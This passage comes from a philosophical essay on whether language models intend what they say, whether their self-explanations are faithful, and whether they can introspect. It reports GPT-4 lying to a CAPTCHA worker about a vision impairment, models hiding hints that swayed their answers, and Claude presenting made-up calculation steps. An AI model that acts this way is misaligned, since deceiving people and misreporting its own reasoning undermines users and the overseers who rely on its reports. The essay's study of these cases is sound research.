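To check that these representations affected the poem, the researchers changed them. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added the representation of "green" instead, the line ended in "green", which made sense but no longer rhymed. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because a probe can show that a model contains information the model never uses. Millière and Buckner therefore require evidence of both presence and use to count something as a representation, and the rhyme experiment provides both.

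It also fits part of what Bratman says about planning. The representation of "rabbit" settled how the line would end, left the model to find words that led there, and ruled out continuations that led elsewhere. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the researchers gives a smaller example. When asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude must have "astronomer" ready before it can write "An", just as a speaker needs "orange" ready to say "an orange".

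These results show that producing one token at a time is compatible with planning, much as a person can plan a sentence she has to say one word at a time. They don't show how often models plan ordinary replies, because they come from a single model and planning ahead helps more with writing rhymes than with most tasks.

The experiment gives no evidence that the planning was conscious, because the researchers measured activations and outputs, neither of which measures awareness. People prepare "orange" without noticing, so this kind of preparation doesn't require awareness even in a creature that has it.

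The plan was not a communicative intention either. It concerned which word would end the line, and the word's sound mattered as much as its meaning. Someone composing a couplet alone may settle on "rabbit" in the same way, without intending to tell anyone about a rabbit. Even an informative intention must be directed at an audience, and nothing in the experiment depended on who would read the poem.

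### Looking for an aim directed at an audience

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a more promising case, from OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4. The model's task was to get an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. The worker jokingly asked whether the model was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

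If the model did intend this, Grice would count its intention as communicative. A liar hides that her statement is false, but unlike a man who plants a handkerchief for a detective to find, she wants her listener to see that she is telling him something and to believe it for that reason. The case also involves an attempt to change what a particular person believes.

However, the evidence for the intention is the text that the model wrote before its reply. In human writing, someone who decides to make up an excuse usually goes on to make one up, so a system that merely continued the text in a likely way would have told the same lie. Whether such text describes what led to a model's answer is a separate problem. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* claims only that models may have something like communicative intentions in "a limited sense", because a human had set the goal.

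Kwon's results bear more directly on Bender and colleagues' claim that language models have no model of the reader's state of mind. All six models represented what the sender of a message wanted, even when the sender only implied it, for example by mentioning that the object was a birthday present for their mother or was going into a portfolio. For these implied messages, the probe was right between 87% and 95% of the time. Their wording revealed more than that of the other messages, but a program using the wording alone was right only 65% of the time. So these models do contain information about at least one aspect of what the user has in mind.

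But representing someone else's intention is different from having one. In three of the six models, the information often failed to affect the reply. When people only wanted to share something they were proud of, Qwen2.5-3B offered unrequested feedback about a third of the time. Kwon then strengthened a pattern in its activations closely related to what the sender wanted, and the share of replies that respected the sender's wish rose from 65% to 98%. This shows that a model's representation of a user can guide what it writes, though it doesn't always. When the representation does guide the reply, the model is adjusting to its audience, but as with gestures, this falls short of producing a sentence in order to inform someone.

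In *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, Bonard holds that genuine communication requires openly displayed intentions that an audience can recognise. Nobody can read such intentions directly off a network with so many interacting parts, so Bonard proposes testing AI systems as psychologists test people. Researchers would specify which mental abilities are enough for human communication, find experiments that detect them, and see whether an AI system gives humanlike results. However, models learn from text that includes descriptions of many such experiments, so a model could pass by reproducing what people typically do in them.

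Combining behavioural tests with changes to a model's activations would give better evidence. Suppose a chatbot gives directions to many users, some of whom have already seen a sign showing that the station is to the left. If it says "left" only to those who haven't, it is adjusting to what they know. Researchers could then find where the model represents what a user knows and change that representation without changing the conversation. If the chatbot now leaves out "left" for someone who hasn't seen the sign, it was saying "left" because it represented the user as not knowing the way. This would be good evidence of something like an informative intention.

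To test for a communicative intention, the researchers would also have to vary whether the user is likely to recognise the reply as an attempt to tell him something. For example, he might mention that the app fills gaps on the screen with meaningless sample sentences. A system that intended him to recognise its reply as an answer should then add a sentence saying that its directions are a real response to his question. If that sentence disappeared when the researchers altered the model's representation of what the user would take the message to be, the parallel with Grice's second clause would be close.

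### What the views of human intention imply for models

If McGinn and Schiffer are right that speakers must be aware of what they mean, none of this evidence is enough to show that language models have communicative intentions. A chatbot that isn't aware of anything could pass every test just described and still mean nothing. Levelt's view has the same consequence, since he thought that people form their messages with awareness. On these views, whether models have communicative intentions depends on whether they are conscious, which experiments on planning don't test.

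Unnsteinsson and Moore allow tacit intentions, which makes it easier for a model to count as having communicative intentions. The rhyme experiment shows that a model can have an internal state that guides its output, as a tacit intention would. But that state would also have to be connected with goals and beliefs that belong to the chatbot as a whole, not only to some part of it. Harris raised the same worry about silent words. It isn't obvious that a chatbot has such goals and beliefs. Leighton notes that a model may conclude in one conversation that an action is right and in the next that it is wrong, with no sign of pressure to reconcile the two. This counts against lasting commitments, but perhaps not against short-lived intentions. The woman giving directions, for example, only had to keep her intention to direct the man until she had told him the way.

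On Dennett's intentional stance, the most permissive view, a chatbot has intentions if describing it as having them best explains what it does. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald take a similar approach to the names that models invent. They asked GPT-4 to describe a real historical figure under a new name, and it wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. This is recognisably Robespierre. Since no one had used the name for him before, the model can't have inherited its reference from the training text, and Lederman and Mahowald suggest that it intended to refer to him. Stone and Stojnić reply that, because the description fits Robespierre, the text would be about him even if a forgetful friend had written it while thinking of another revolutionary, Paul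 Barras. The example therefore gives little reason to posit an intention.

Most views that replace intention with habit or signalling don't fit machines well, though they might seem better suited to them. A chatbot that answers whatever anyone asks is a good example of talk as routine, but Mazzone and Campisi count a routine action as intentional only if it serves a goal that the person could have consciously adopted, so they too require a being capable of consciousness. Strawson's narrow sense of communication requires understanding, which he denies to anything without experience.

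Armstrong requires less, only that the sender signal partly because of the effect on the receiver's state of mind. People's rankings shaped the chatbot's replies according to how those replies affected readers, but the readers were the raters, not the man looking for the station. Natural selection also shaped the chemical signals of bacteria by their effects, and Armstrong doesn't count those as communication between minds. He would want to know whether the chatbot itself controls what it says in light of how *this* reader will respond, and whether it has a mind at all. The street sign experiment would help answer the first question but not the second.

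## Whether models' explanations describe how their outputs were produced

The man looking for the station could ask the chatbot why it wrote "Turn left at the bakery", and he would get a sensible-sounding answer with much less work than altering its activations. Such a self-explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. Researchers have found that some self-explanations are faithful, many leave out something important, and a few describe steps the model doesn't seem to have taken.

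### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The clearest mismatch comes from the Anthropic team that found Claude 3.5 Haiku planning its rhymes. Nobody programmed Claude to do arithmetic, so the team wanted to know how it adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes two paths that run side by side:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. It treats the sum as roughly 36 plus roughly 60 and arrives at something near 92.
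- The other path works out the last digit. It picks up that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that such sums end in 5.

Claude combines the two, and the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the team asked how it had got 95, Claude replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it does give 95. But the team had traced how Claude produced the answer in that same conversation and again found the two paths.

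The last-digit path affects what Claude writes. Claude also uses it to complete references to the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959 (the year before the journal began), and 6 plus 9 gives a last digit of 5. When the team swapped the part that handles 6 plus 9 for the part that handles 9 plus 9, Claude's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Claude learned to explain addition from people's written explanations. Those don't describe how to add inside a neural network, so Claude had to develop its own way of adding during training. Anyone who went to school could have given the same explanation without knowing anything about Claude, which resembles what Nisbett and Wilson found in people. The team's method captures only part of what happens inside the model, so Claude may also have carried a 1 without the method detecting it. But the two paths are enough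 to account for the answer, and Claude's explanation is the only reason to think it carried anything.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model takes this text as input as it continues writing, so the working can help produce the answer as well as report on it. This makes it better evidence of how the model reached its answer than an explanation requested afterwards, but the model can still leave things out.

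Researchers test whether a model's explanation describes how its output was produced by planting an influence and checking whether the explanation mentions it, much as Nisbett and Wilson did with their students. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts, such as an answer that an expert had supposedly suggested. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning didn't mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two newer models. When a hint influenced their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

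Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anybody can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question without a hint, and then again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. If it switched to that option, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Another model then judged whether the chain of thought openly relied on the hint. For the five hints that consisted of added text, the results were:

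| What the hint said | Answers it influenced | Share that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this letter | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

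Nisbett and Wilson could only estimate how many students their word pairs had influenced. A researcher studying a model can run it on the same question with and without the hint, so she can usually tell which answers the hint changed.

The percentages depend heavily on the test, though. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice that of Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were blunter, the judge may have been more lenient, and the model may have changed between the studies. The percentages also depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. For the hint giving a professor's opinion, a cruder method that accepted any mention of him gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%. So models nearly always mentioned the professor, but they often reasoned as though his opinion had made no difference.

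Most users read only the final answer, but a keyword search found the hint in 28.6% of answers, compared with about 87.5% of chains of thought. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the hint appeared in 93% of chains of thought and in none of the answers.

Models seem more likely to disclose their use of a hint when it has to be worked out, such as an answer hidden in a piece of modular arithmetic. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports that eleven models tended to write out how they had used such a hint, even when it was easy enough to decode silently. No one had told them to conceal it. Training may simply have given them a habit of writing out their reasoning.

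### Preferences picked up along the way

A chatbot in use may come across subtler influences, such as a user's emails. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open-weight models about matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They also supplied evidence of which side the user favoured, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as browsing history. The models received this evidence either in the user's message or through a tool, as when a chatbot looks something up. A model's reasoning counted as open about the influence only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user, so mentioning the user's views wasn't enough.

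All 15 models stated this decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, and also when the evidence came through a tool rather than in a message. The difference between messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. The models could read the evidence well enough, since each of the 11 that the researchers asked which side it pointed to was right more than 80% of the time.

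But some answers may have agreed with the user by chance, in which case there was no decision to state. The questions had only two sides, and the answers took the user's side 58% of the time when a summary appeared in the message and 43% when raw material came from a tool. The researchers reduced this problem by leaving out questions on which a model took a firm position without any evidence about the user, but chance could still account for part of the difference.

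### Editing a text to change one's own verdict

Another way to check an explanation is to make the change it describes and see whether the output changes. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models classify texts, for example by judging whether a film review was positive or negative. Each model then had to edit the text as little as possible so that it would give the opposite verdict. This edit served as the explanation, and the researchers counted it as faithful if the model gave the opposite verdict when shown the edited text.

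Larger models did much better at this. The share of verdicts that flipped rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The researchers also had the models name the important parts of the text before editing them. The edits became smaller and closer to the words that people had marked as important, which made the explanations more convincing to people. But the edits also flipped fewer verdicts, so the explanations were less accurate about the model.

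A model that flips its own verdict on a text by changing "dull" to "gripping" may simply know what the words mean. The same edit would change almost any reader's mind, so it doesn't show that the model has looked inside itself. It would be evidence of self-knowledge if a model were better at flipping its own verdicts than those of another equally capable model. Kalyvas and colleagues say that the edits are useful evidence of what a model relies on, but don't give direct access to its reasoning.

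### Relief from a tool that does nothing

Models can also report on their own states, for instance by describing themselves as frustrated. To test such reports, Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, a task without telling them it was impossible. They had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason, and rate their distress from 1 to 7 with every action. Some runs included a tool that was recommended in its description for "elevated processing strain", but it only returned a message that the reset was complete.

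After the models used this tool, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points. In one case Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" and a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" and a 3, although its chance of success had not improved. A tool that only checked whether the system was running had less effect on every model and none on Opus. The first tool's soothing description was mainly responsible for the drop, because ratings fell just as much when the tool kept that description but returned a neutral message.

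Szeider concludes that these reports are a poor guide to how a task is going. That seems right, but the reports could still be true. A patient who takes a sugar pill and says the pain has eased may be telling the truth, and Szeider allows that the ratings might accurately track an internal state that a few words can change.

The tool's description may also explain some of the fall. It told models to use the tool when they noticed strain, so a model that used it had a reason to report strain at that moment and less reason to do so afterwards. This can't explain all of the fall, because models with this tool gave lower ratings over the whole session than models with a neutral tool.

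### Training models to explain themselves

If models explain themselves badly because they learned from human explanations, training them on better ones might help. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) tried this in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, using two fairly small models that classified short texts. They hid one word of a text at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in its classification dropped. In "I hate waking up early", for example, hiding "hate" might lower confidence the most. They then trained the model to name the most influential word when asked.

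On one task, hiding the word the larger model named as important changed its verdict 14% of the time before training and 25.5% afterwards. The explanations improved, but most still failed the test. Scores also rose in most other conditions. Training a model to name the important word also made it better at editing the text to reverse its verdict, which suggests it had learned something more general than a way of phrasing answers.

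Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe patterns in their activations. For example, a pattern might be active whenever a text mentions a city. The researchers fed the pattern to a model as if it were a word and trained the model to say what sort of text activates it. They wanted to know whether a model could describe its own patterns better than another model could describe them.

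Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 at describing single patterns in its own activations. On the same patterns, a similar-sized model from another company scored 70, and a Llama model nearly nine times as large scored at most 74. The gaps were much wider when the models had to describe whole sets of activations. Li and colleagues call a model's advantage in describing itself privileged access.

"Access" may be too strong a word, however. Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative of the model, scored 77 on the same patterns. It has no privileged access to its successor, so its score probably comes from having similar patterns. The researchers also gave the explainer the pattern it had to describe, which is easier than noticing during a conversation which of one's own patterns is shaping the reply.

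### What a self-explanation is for

Claude's explanation "I carried the 1" is useless to a reader who wants to know how Claude added 36 and 59, but useful to one who wants to see why the answer is 95. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. A doctor, for example, could check a model's case for a diagnosis against the patient's symptoms without needing to know how the model arrived at it.

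Yet Herrewijnen and colleagues also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The two positions are compatible because the doctor can use an explanation in two ways. If she checks the evidence herself, she can judge the argument by its steps, whatever its source. But if the explanation persuades her to trust the model with the next patient, it has to describe how the model actually decides.

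Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a third standard: a faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model's explanation for diagnosing heart disease includes the patient's age, its answer may well change for a younger patient. Mayne and colleagues had language models predict the answers of 18 other models to 7,000 questions of this kind, with and without the explanation of an earlier answer. They measured the share of prediction errors that the explanation removed. For example, if predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation removes a third of the errors.

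On this measure, the models' explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. They did better than explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the family of models. Nisbett and Wilson asked for this comparison with an outside observer, and the models pass it only narrowly, since the outsider's explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

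Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

These explanations may help people less than they help language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Seeing its explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Language models doing the same task improved far more.

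Mayne and colleagues also argue that hint tests are becoming useless because better models no longer follow the hints. But the models in Young's study switched to the hinted answer between 20% and 45% of the time, on average. Prediction still has the advantage of testing explanations when nobody is trying to trick the model.

Still, testing whether an explanation helps people predict a model's outputs can't replace tracing its computation for every purpose. The explanation "I carried the 1" would barely improve people's predictions, because everyone already expects Claude to add small numbers correctly. An explanation that did improve predictions could still be wrong about the steps the model took.

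Predictions are better for checking a speaker's stated reasons than for checking the process that produced her words. If a chatbot says it wrote "left" because the man wants to get to the station, it should give a different answer to a man who wants to get to the museum on the other side of town. Anyone can check this without tracing the model's activations. So a model could answer Anscombe's question "Why?" correctly and still be as wrong about how it produced its answer as Claude was about how it did addition.

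### From a false explanation to the absence of intention

Suppose the chatbot says that it worked out the directions by looking at a map, when it had no map. A sceptic might argue:

1. The chatbot's account of how it came to write "left" is false.
2. Therefore, it didn't intend to tell the man to go left.

This doesn't follow, as the students who said "Tide" show. It would follow if intending to say something required knowing how you came to say it, but then hardly anyone would ever intend to say anything.

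Schiffer's transparency thesis is a more plausible premise to add, but it requires only that a speaker can say *what* she means, and the chatbot's mistake is not about what it meant. The sceptic would need a chatbot that gets the content wrong, for instance by insisting that it had told the man to go right. Claude's explanation of its sum did not misstate the answer it had given.

The sceptic has a better case when the explanation is the only evidence of an intention. The claim that GPT-4 intended to deceive the CAPTCHA worker, for example, rested on the reasoning it wrote out first, and models' written reasoning is often incomplete or wrong. Even so, discounting the explanation removes a reason to believe in the intention without giving a reason to deny it.

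A false explanation can be a sign that the model was aiming at something. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that when Claude gets a hard maths problem with a hint about the answer, it sometimes works backwards, finding steps that would lead to the hinted answer and presenting them as its calculation. This misrepresents how Claude reached the answer, but Claude chose the steps to arrive there. That is more goal-directed than an honest mistake, though it isn't yet an intention to communicate.

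### From a fluent explanation to a plan

A model's fluent explanation of its output may not describe how the output was produced. If the chatbot says "I mentioned the bakery first because you would need a landmark", it sounds like a report of a plan that took the man's needs into account. But Claude gives equally fluent reports of things that apparently didn't happen. When the Anthropic team asked it for the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily work out, it claimed to have done a calculation, and they found no evidence of one. Their method can miss things, but it did find the intermediate step when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64. People can also give fluent explanations that don't describe why they acted, as the split-brain patient did when he said he was going to get a Coke.

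The missing premise is that the explanation depends on the plan, so that the model would have given a different explanation if it had planned something else or nothing. Fluency is no evidence of this, because a model trained on millions of human explanations can produce a fluent one whether or not it depends on a plan.

The rhyme experiment could be extended to test the premise. Researchers would stop Claude after the first line and ask which word will end the next one. Then they would replace "rabbit" with "green" in its activations and ask again. If it still answered "rabbit", it would only be guessing from the first line, as any reader could. If it answered "green", its answer would depend on what they had changed. They would also have to ask it unrelated questions, in case the change made it write "green" whatever they asked.

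### From a real intention to an accurate account of it

Even if a test like this shows that a chatbot had a plan, the chatbot's explanation of what it wrote could be wrong for two different reasons.

A model's explanation might leave out a plan for two reasons. First, the plan might not influence the explanation. Claude's two paths for addition produced the number 95 but had no visible effect on what Claude said about how it got there, and the same could be true of a plan to give someone directions. Second, the plan might influence what the model writes without the model reporting it. GPT-OSS-120B often referred to a hint while reasoning and then left it out of its answer. A model that intends to deceive has a particular reason not to report its intention, since an honest account would reveal the deception.

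So the argument requires two further premises: that the explanation draws on the intention, and that the model reports what it draws on. There is some evidence for the first. Li and colleagues found that training can teach a model to describe some of its activations, and Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for models that explain themselves, but neither studied intentions. A more direct approach is concept injection, in which researchers add the pattern for a known concept to a model's activations and see whether its reports change. The second premise is harder to rely on because habit or training can cause a model to misreport what it draws on, even when it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

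In people, both premises seem to hold much better for content than for process, and the same might be true of models. But most experiments on models have been about causes, such as hints and influential words, and hardly any have asked a model what it meant. A chatbot can also reread its earlier words when someone asks about them, so it can use them to say what it "meant", just as the man could. This obstacle doesn't arise with the woman's unnoticed gesture.

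## Whether a model can tell an output it intended from one put in its mouth

Researchers can test whether a chatbot relies on more than rereading its own words by inserting a word it didn't choose into its reply, then asking whether it meant to say it. Text inserted this way, as if the model had written it, is called a prefill. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, used prefills to test whether Claude uses its own earlier activations when it answers. If it does, it may be introspecting, which means reporting an internal state through a process that depends on that state and not only on observing its own behaviour.

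### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out four criteria that a model's report about itself must meet to count as introspective:

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report is true. | Claude says it carried the 1, when it added the numbers another way. |
| Grounding | If the state had been different, the report would have been different too. | A model correctly says it is a transformer (the usual design for a language model), but only because its training taught it to say so. |
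| Internality | The state affects the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written. | A model notices that it keeps mentioning the sea, and infers that it is preoccupied with the sea. |
| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the fact that it is in the state, before or while reporting it. | Researchers stimulate the activations for "love". Asked what it is thinking about, the model begins "I am thinking about", and "love" comes out as the likeliest next word. |

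The "love" report may well be true, and it depends on the model's internal state. But nothing in the model had registered that it was thinking about love before the word came out. Lindsey says his experiments don't directly show metacognitive representation. He looks for indirect evidence by asking questions whose answers the state can't produce by itself. A tendency to say "love" doesn't make a model more likely to say "yes" when someone asks whether it notices an unexpected thought, so a "yes" suggests the model has also registered the state.

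### The word "bread"

The prefill experiment went like this:

1. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word it thought about when it read the sentence.
2. He filled in Claude's reply with a random word, such as "bread".
3. He asked whether Claude had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude usually said it was an accident.
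4. He repeated the conversation, but this time he added the activation pattern for "bread" while Claude was processing the sentence, before the reply. Claude was now more likely to say it had meant the word.

Step 4 uses concept injection. Lindsey found the pattern for "bread" by recording Claude's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activations after the same request about other words.

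Claude's answer in step 3 proves little by itself because anyone reading the conversation could see that "bread" was out of place. Step 4 is more informative because the text is the same as before. Claude also made up reasons for having thought of the injected word, much as people in the choice blindness experiments defended photographs they hadn't chosen. In the "bread" example, it then found its own reason bizarre and backed down.

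Lindsey tried 50 pairs of sentences and words, and used several controls. He sometimes injected a different word from the one in the reply, to check that Claude wasn't just reacting to any disturbance. He also injected "bread" after the reply, while Claude was processing the question about whether it had meant the word. This didn't have a similar effect, so it isn't enough for the concept to be active when Claude answers. He also had Claude copy out the original sentence, to check that the injection hadn't overwritten what it was reading.

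Lindsey tested nine Claude models, along with versions trained to avoid refusing requests. Injection reduced the rate of disavowals most in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and many of the others showed a smaller effect. In Opus 4.1, the effect peaked at a layer slightly over halfway through the network. Injecting at a layer about two-thirds of the way through, which worked best in his other tests of whether Claude could report injected concepts, did not reduce disavowals. So Claude probably uses different mechanisms for different kinds of report.

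A model could decide whether it meant a word by working out from scratch what it would have said, or by checking what it had been about to say. Lindsey thinks the results favour checking, though he describes a range of possibilities between the two. The injection may have given Claude something like a plan to say "bread", or it may only have made the sentence seem related to bread. Either would make "bread" a more reasonable answer. The experiment shows that Claude relies on something it stored while reading, but not that it stored a plan.

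### How an earlier state can affect a later answer

As a model processes a text, it stores results for each token at every layer in a cache. When it answers a later question, attention lets it draw on these results for each new token instead of starting from the words alone. It is a little like a reader who can consult their own margin notes as well as the text.

In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues tested whether the cache alone could carry evidence of an injection. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, while it processed the first part of a conversation with text fixed in advance. They then stopped the injection and asked the model whether there had been one. Because the text was fixed, the model could not infer the answer from it, and the injection was no longer directly altering its activations.

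With a bare question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then gave the model a document explaining how it could draw on its cache, together with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. The information was already present with the bare question. Layers near the end of the network strongly favoured "yes", but the last few layers reduced this before the model answered.

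When the researchers asked a vaguer question, about whether some concept seemed especially salient, a page of meaningless filler text raised accuracy from 68% to 84%. The explanation also lowered a larger Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. We therefore can't conclude that the model understood the explanation and followed it. Prompting can bring out a report, but nobody can yet say in general which prompts will.

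Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, came closer to testing for a plan. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to "Think of a food" and say why it was interesting. The chatbot version tended to choose the same food each time, which suggests it had settled on one before it began to write. When they started its reply with "Haggis is", it usually reported afterwards that someone had prefilled the reply.

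They then replaced the part of the cache that held the user's question with the part from a conversation in which the user had asked about haggis. The model stopped reporting the prefill. When the model had freely chosen its own food, replacing the cached question with the one about haggis made it falsely report a prefill. The first replacement worked for all five topics they tried and the second for all eight, at least with suitable timing. They could make the replacement after the model had finished its reply, so the comparison must have happened just before it gave its verdict.

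Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret this as the model comparing its reply with an intention it stored earlier. A simpler explanation is that replacing the cache changed what the model took the question to be, since an answer about pizza would be suspicious if the user had asked about haggis, whatever the model had planned to say. But this can't explain why the model objected to "Haggis is" in the first place, because haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food". The model must have been comparing haggis with something more specific than the question, such as the food it would normally choose. That could be a general preference rather than a plan it made in that conversation.

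### Injected thoughts

Lindsey also told Claude that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To succeed, Claude had to say that it noticed an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. The order mattered because Claude might otherwise have noticed the injection only after seeing the word in its own reply.

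Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the layer and strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, neither claimed to detect one. In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", Claude denied detecting a thought but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the concept dominated its replies, which eventually became garbled.

The injections didn't make Claude more likely to say "yes" to other questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. When Lindsey told it to discuss any concept it liked if it noticed nothing, the success rate was still 18%, so it wasn't claiming to detect a thought just as an excuse to talk about the concept. But Claude needed to know what to look for. When he simply asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

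These results satisfy the grounding and internality criteria better than most reports do. But a successful report of "bread" is evidence only about the word, not about what having it injected was like. Claude often described the injected thought as intense or intrusive, and Lindsey warns that it may have invented these details.

### Noticing something without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injected-thought test on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. The models detected injections much more often than they correctly named the injected concept. Qwen detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but its best rate for naming the concept was 13.9%. Llama's best rates were 31.7% for detection and 12.9% for naming.

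When the models named the wrong concept, their most common answer was "apple", at 74.8% for Qwen and 21.3% for Llama. They seem to have detected something unusual and then given a common, concrete word. If they had had partial access to the injected concept, their mistakes should have been related to it, such as "river" for "ocean".

Three further experiments support this. In the original conversation, the model first acknowledges the instructions by saying "Ok". When Lederman and Mahowald replaced that "Ok" with the word they were going to inject, the models became much better at naming the concept but only somewhat better at detecting the injection. When they stopped injecting before Qwen began its reply, it detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept less. Qwen's wrong guesses also tended to come about 12 words into its reply, while right ones could take more than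 40. The model may therefore give right answers because the injection gradually pushes it to talk about the concept, as in Lindsey's "love" example, rather than because it recognised the concept.

Models' reports of detecting an injection may partly reflect a tendency to say "yes". At many layers, an injected model was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on layers where this happened less, but at one of those, Qwen still said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. Its "yes" rate was higher for injected thoughts than for any of the control questions, so this tendency doesn't explain the whole effect.

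Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that their model had more information about the content of an injection. In their best condition, when the injected concept was "programming", the model picked it from a list almost every time, but it never correctly identified "bread" or "cats". Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injected concept can make its own name more likely without the model recognising the injection. That is possible but hard to test when the correct answer is also the word that the injection makes more likely.

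The prefill experiment avoids part of this problem. Claude didn't have to name the injected concept, and it mattered whether the concept matched the word in the reply. A mechanism that only detected something unusual would treat "bread" the same as an unrelated word. So the result must depend on content in some way, even if Claude couldn't have said what it was.

### Mechanisms and training

Two studies have looked inside models for the mechanism that detects injected thoughts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma3-27B has internal features that make it answer "no" by default when asked about an injected thought. Other features respond to injections and suppress this default. Mostly separate mechanisms, in later layers, identify the injected concept, which fits what Lederman and Mahowald found.

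Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked three smaller models to say which of ten words in a text had received an injection, or to answer "none". The text was always the same, and the researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the models couldn't draw on anything they had already written. After an injection, the models picked the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, when guessing would give 10%. These figures are for concepts the researchers chose because the models located them well. Without an injection, the models correctly answered "none" 63% to 89% of the time.

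One small group of attention heads affected whether the models reported an injection, and another helped determine which position they reported. When Zou and colleagues made the two groups respond to injections in different places, the models usually reported the place the second group responded to. When the researchers reset the first group to its normal state, the models often stopped reporting a position. This is good evidence that an internal change can lead to a report without passing through the text.

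Training has a large effect on whether a model can detect injections. Before its chatbot training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. In another model, OLMo, Macar and colleagues traced the improvement to the stage of training that compares better and worse replies. Training it only to imitate the better ones didn't help. When they removed the pattern in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained pattern raised detection by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms, even for concepts that weren't used to train it. So a low score doesn't show that a model lacks the information. But a model that learns to report injections may not become any better at reporting its plans.

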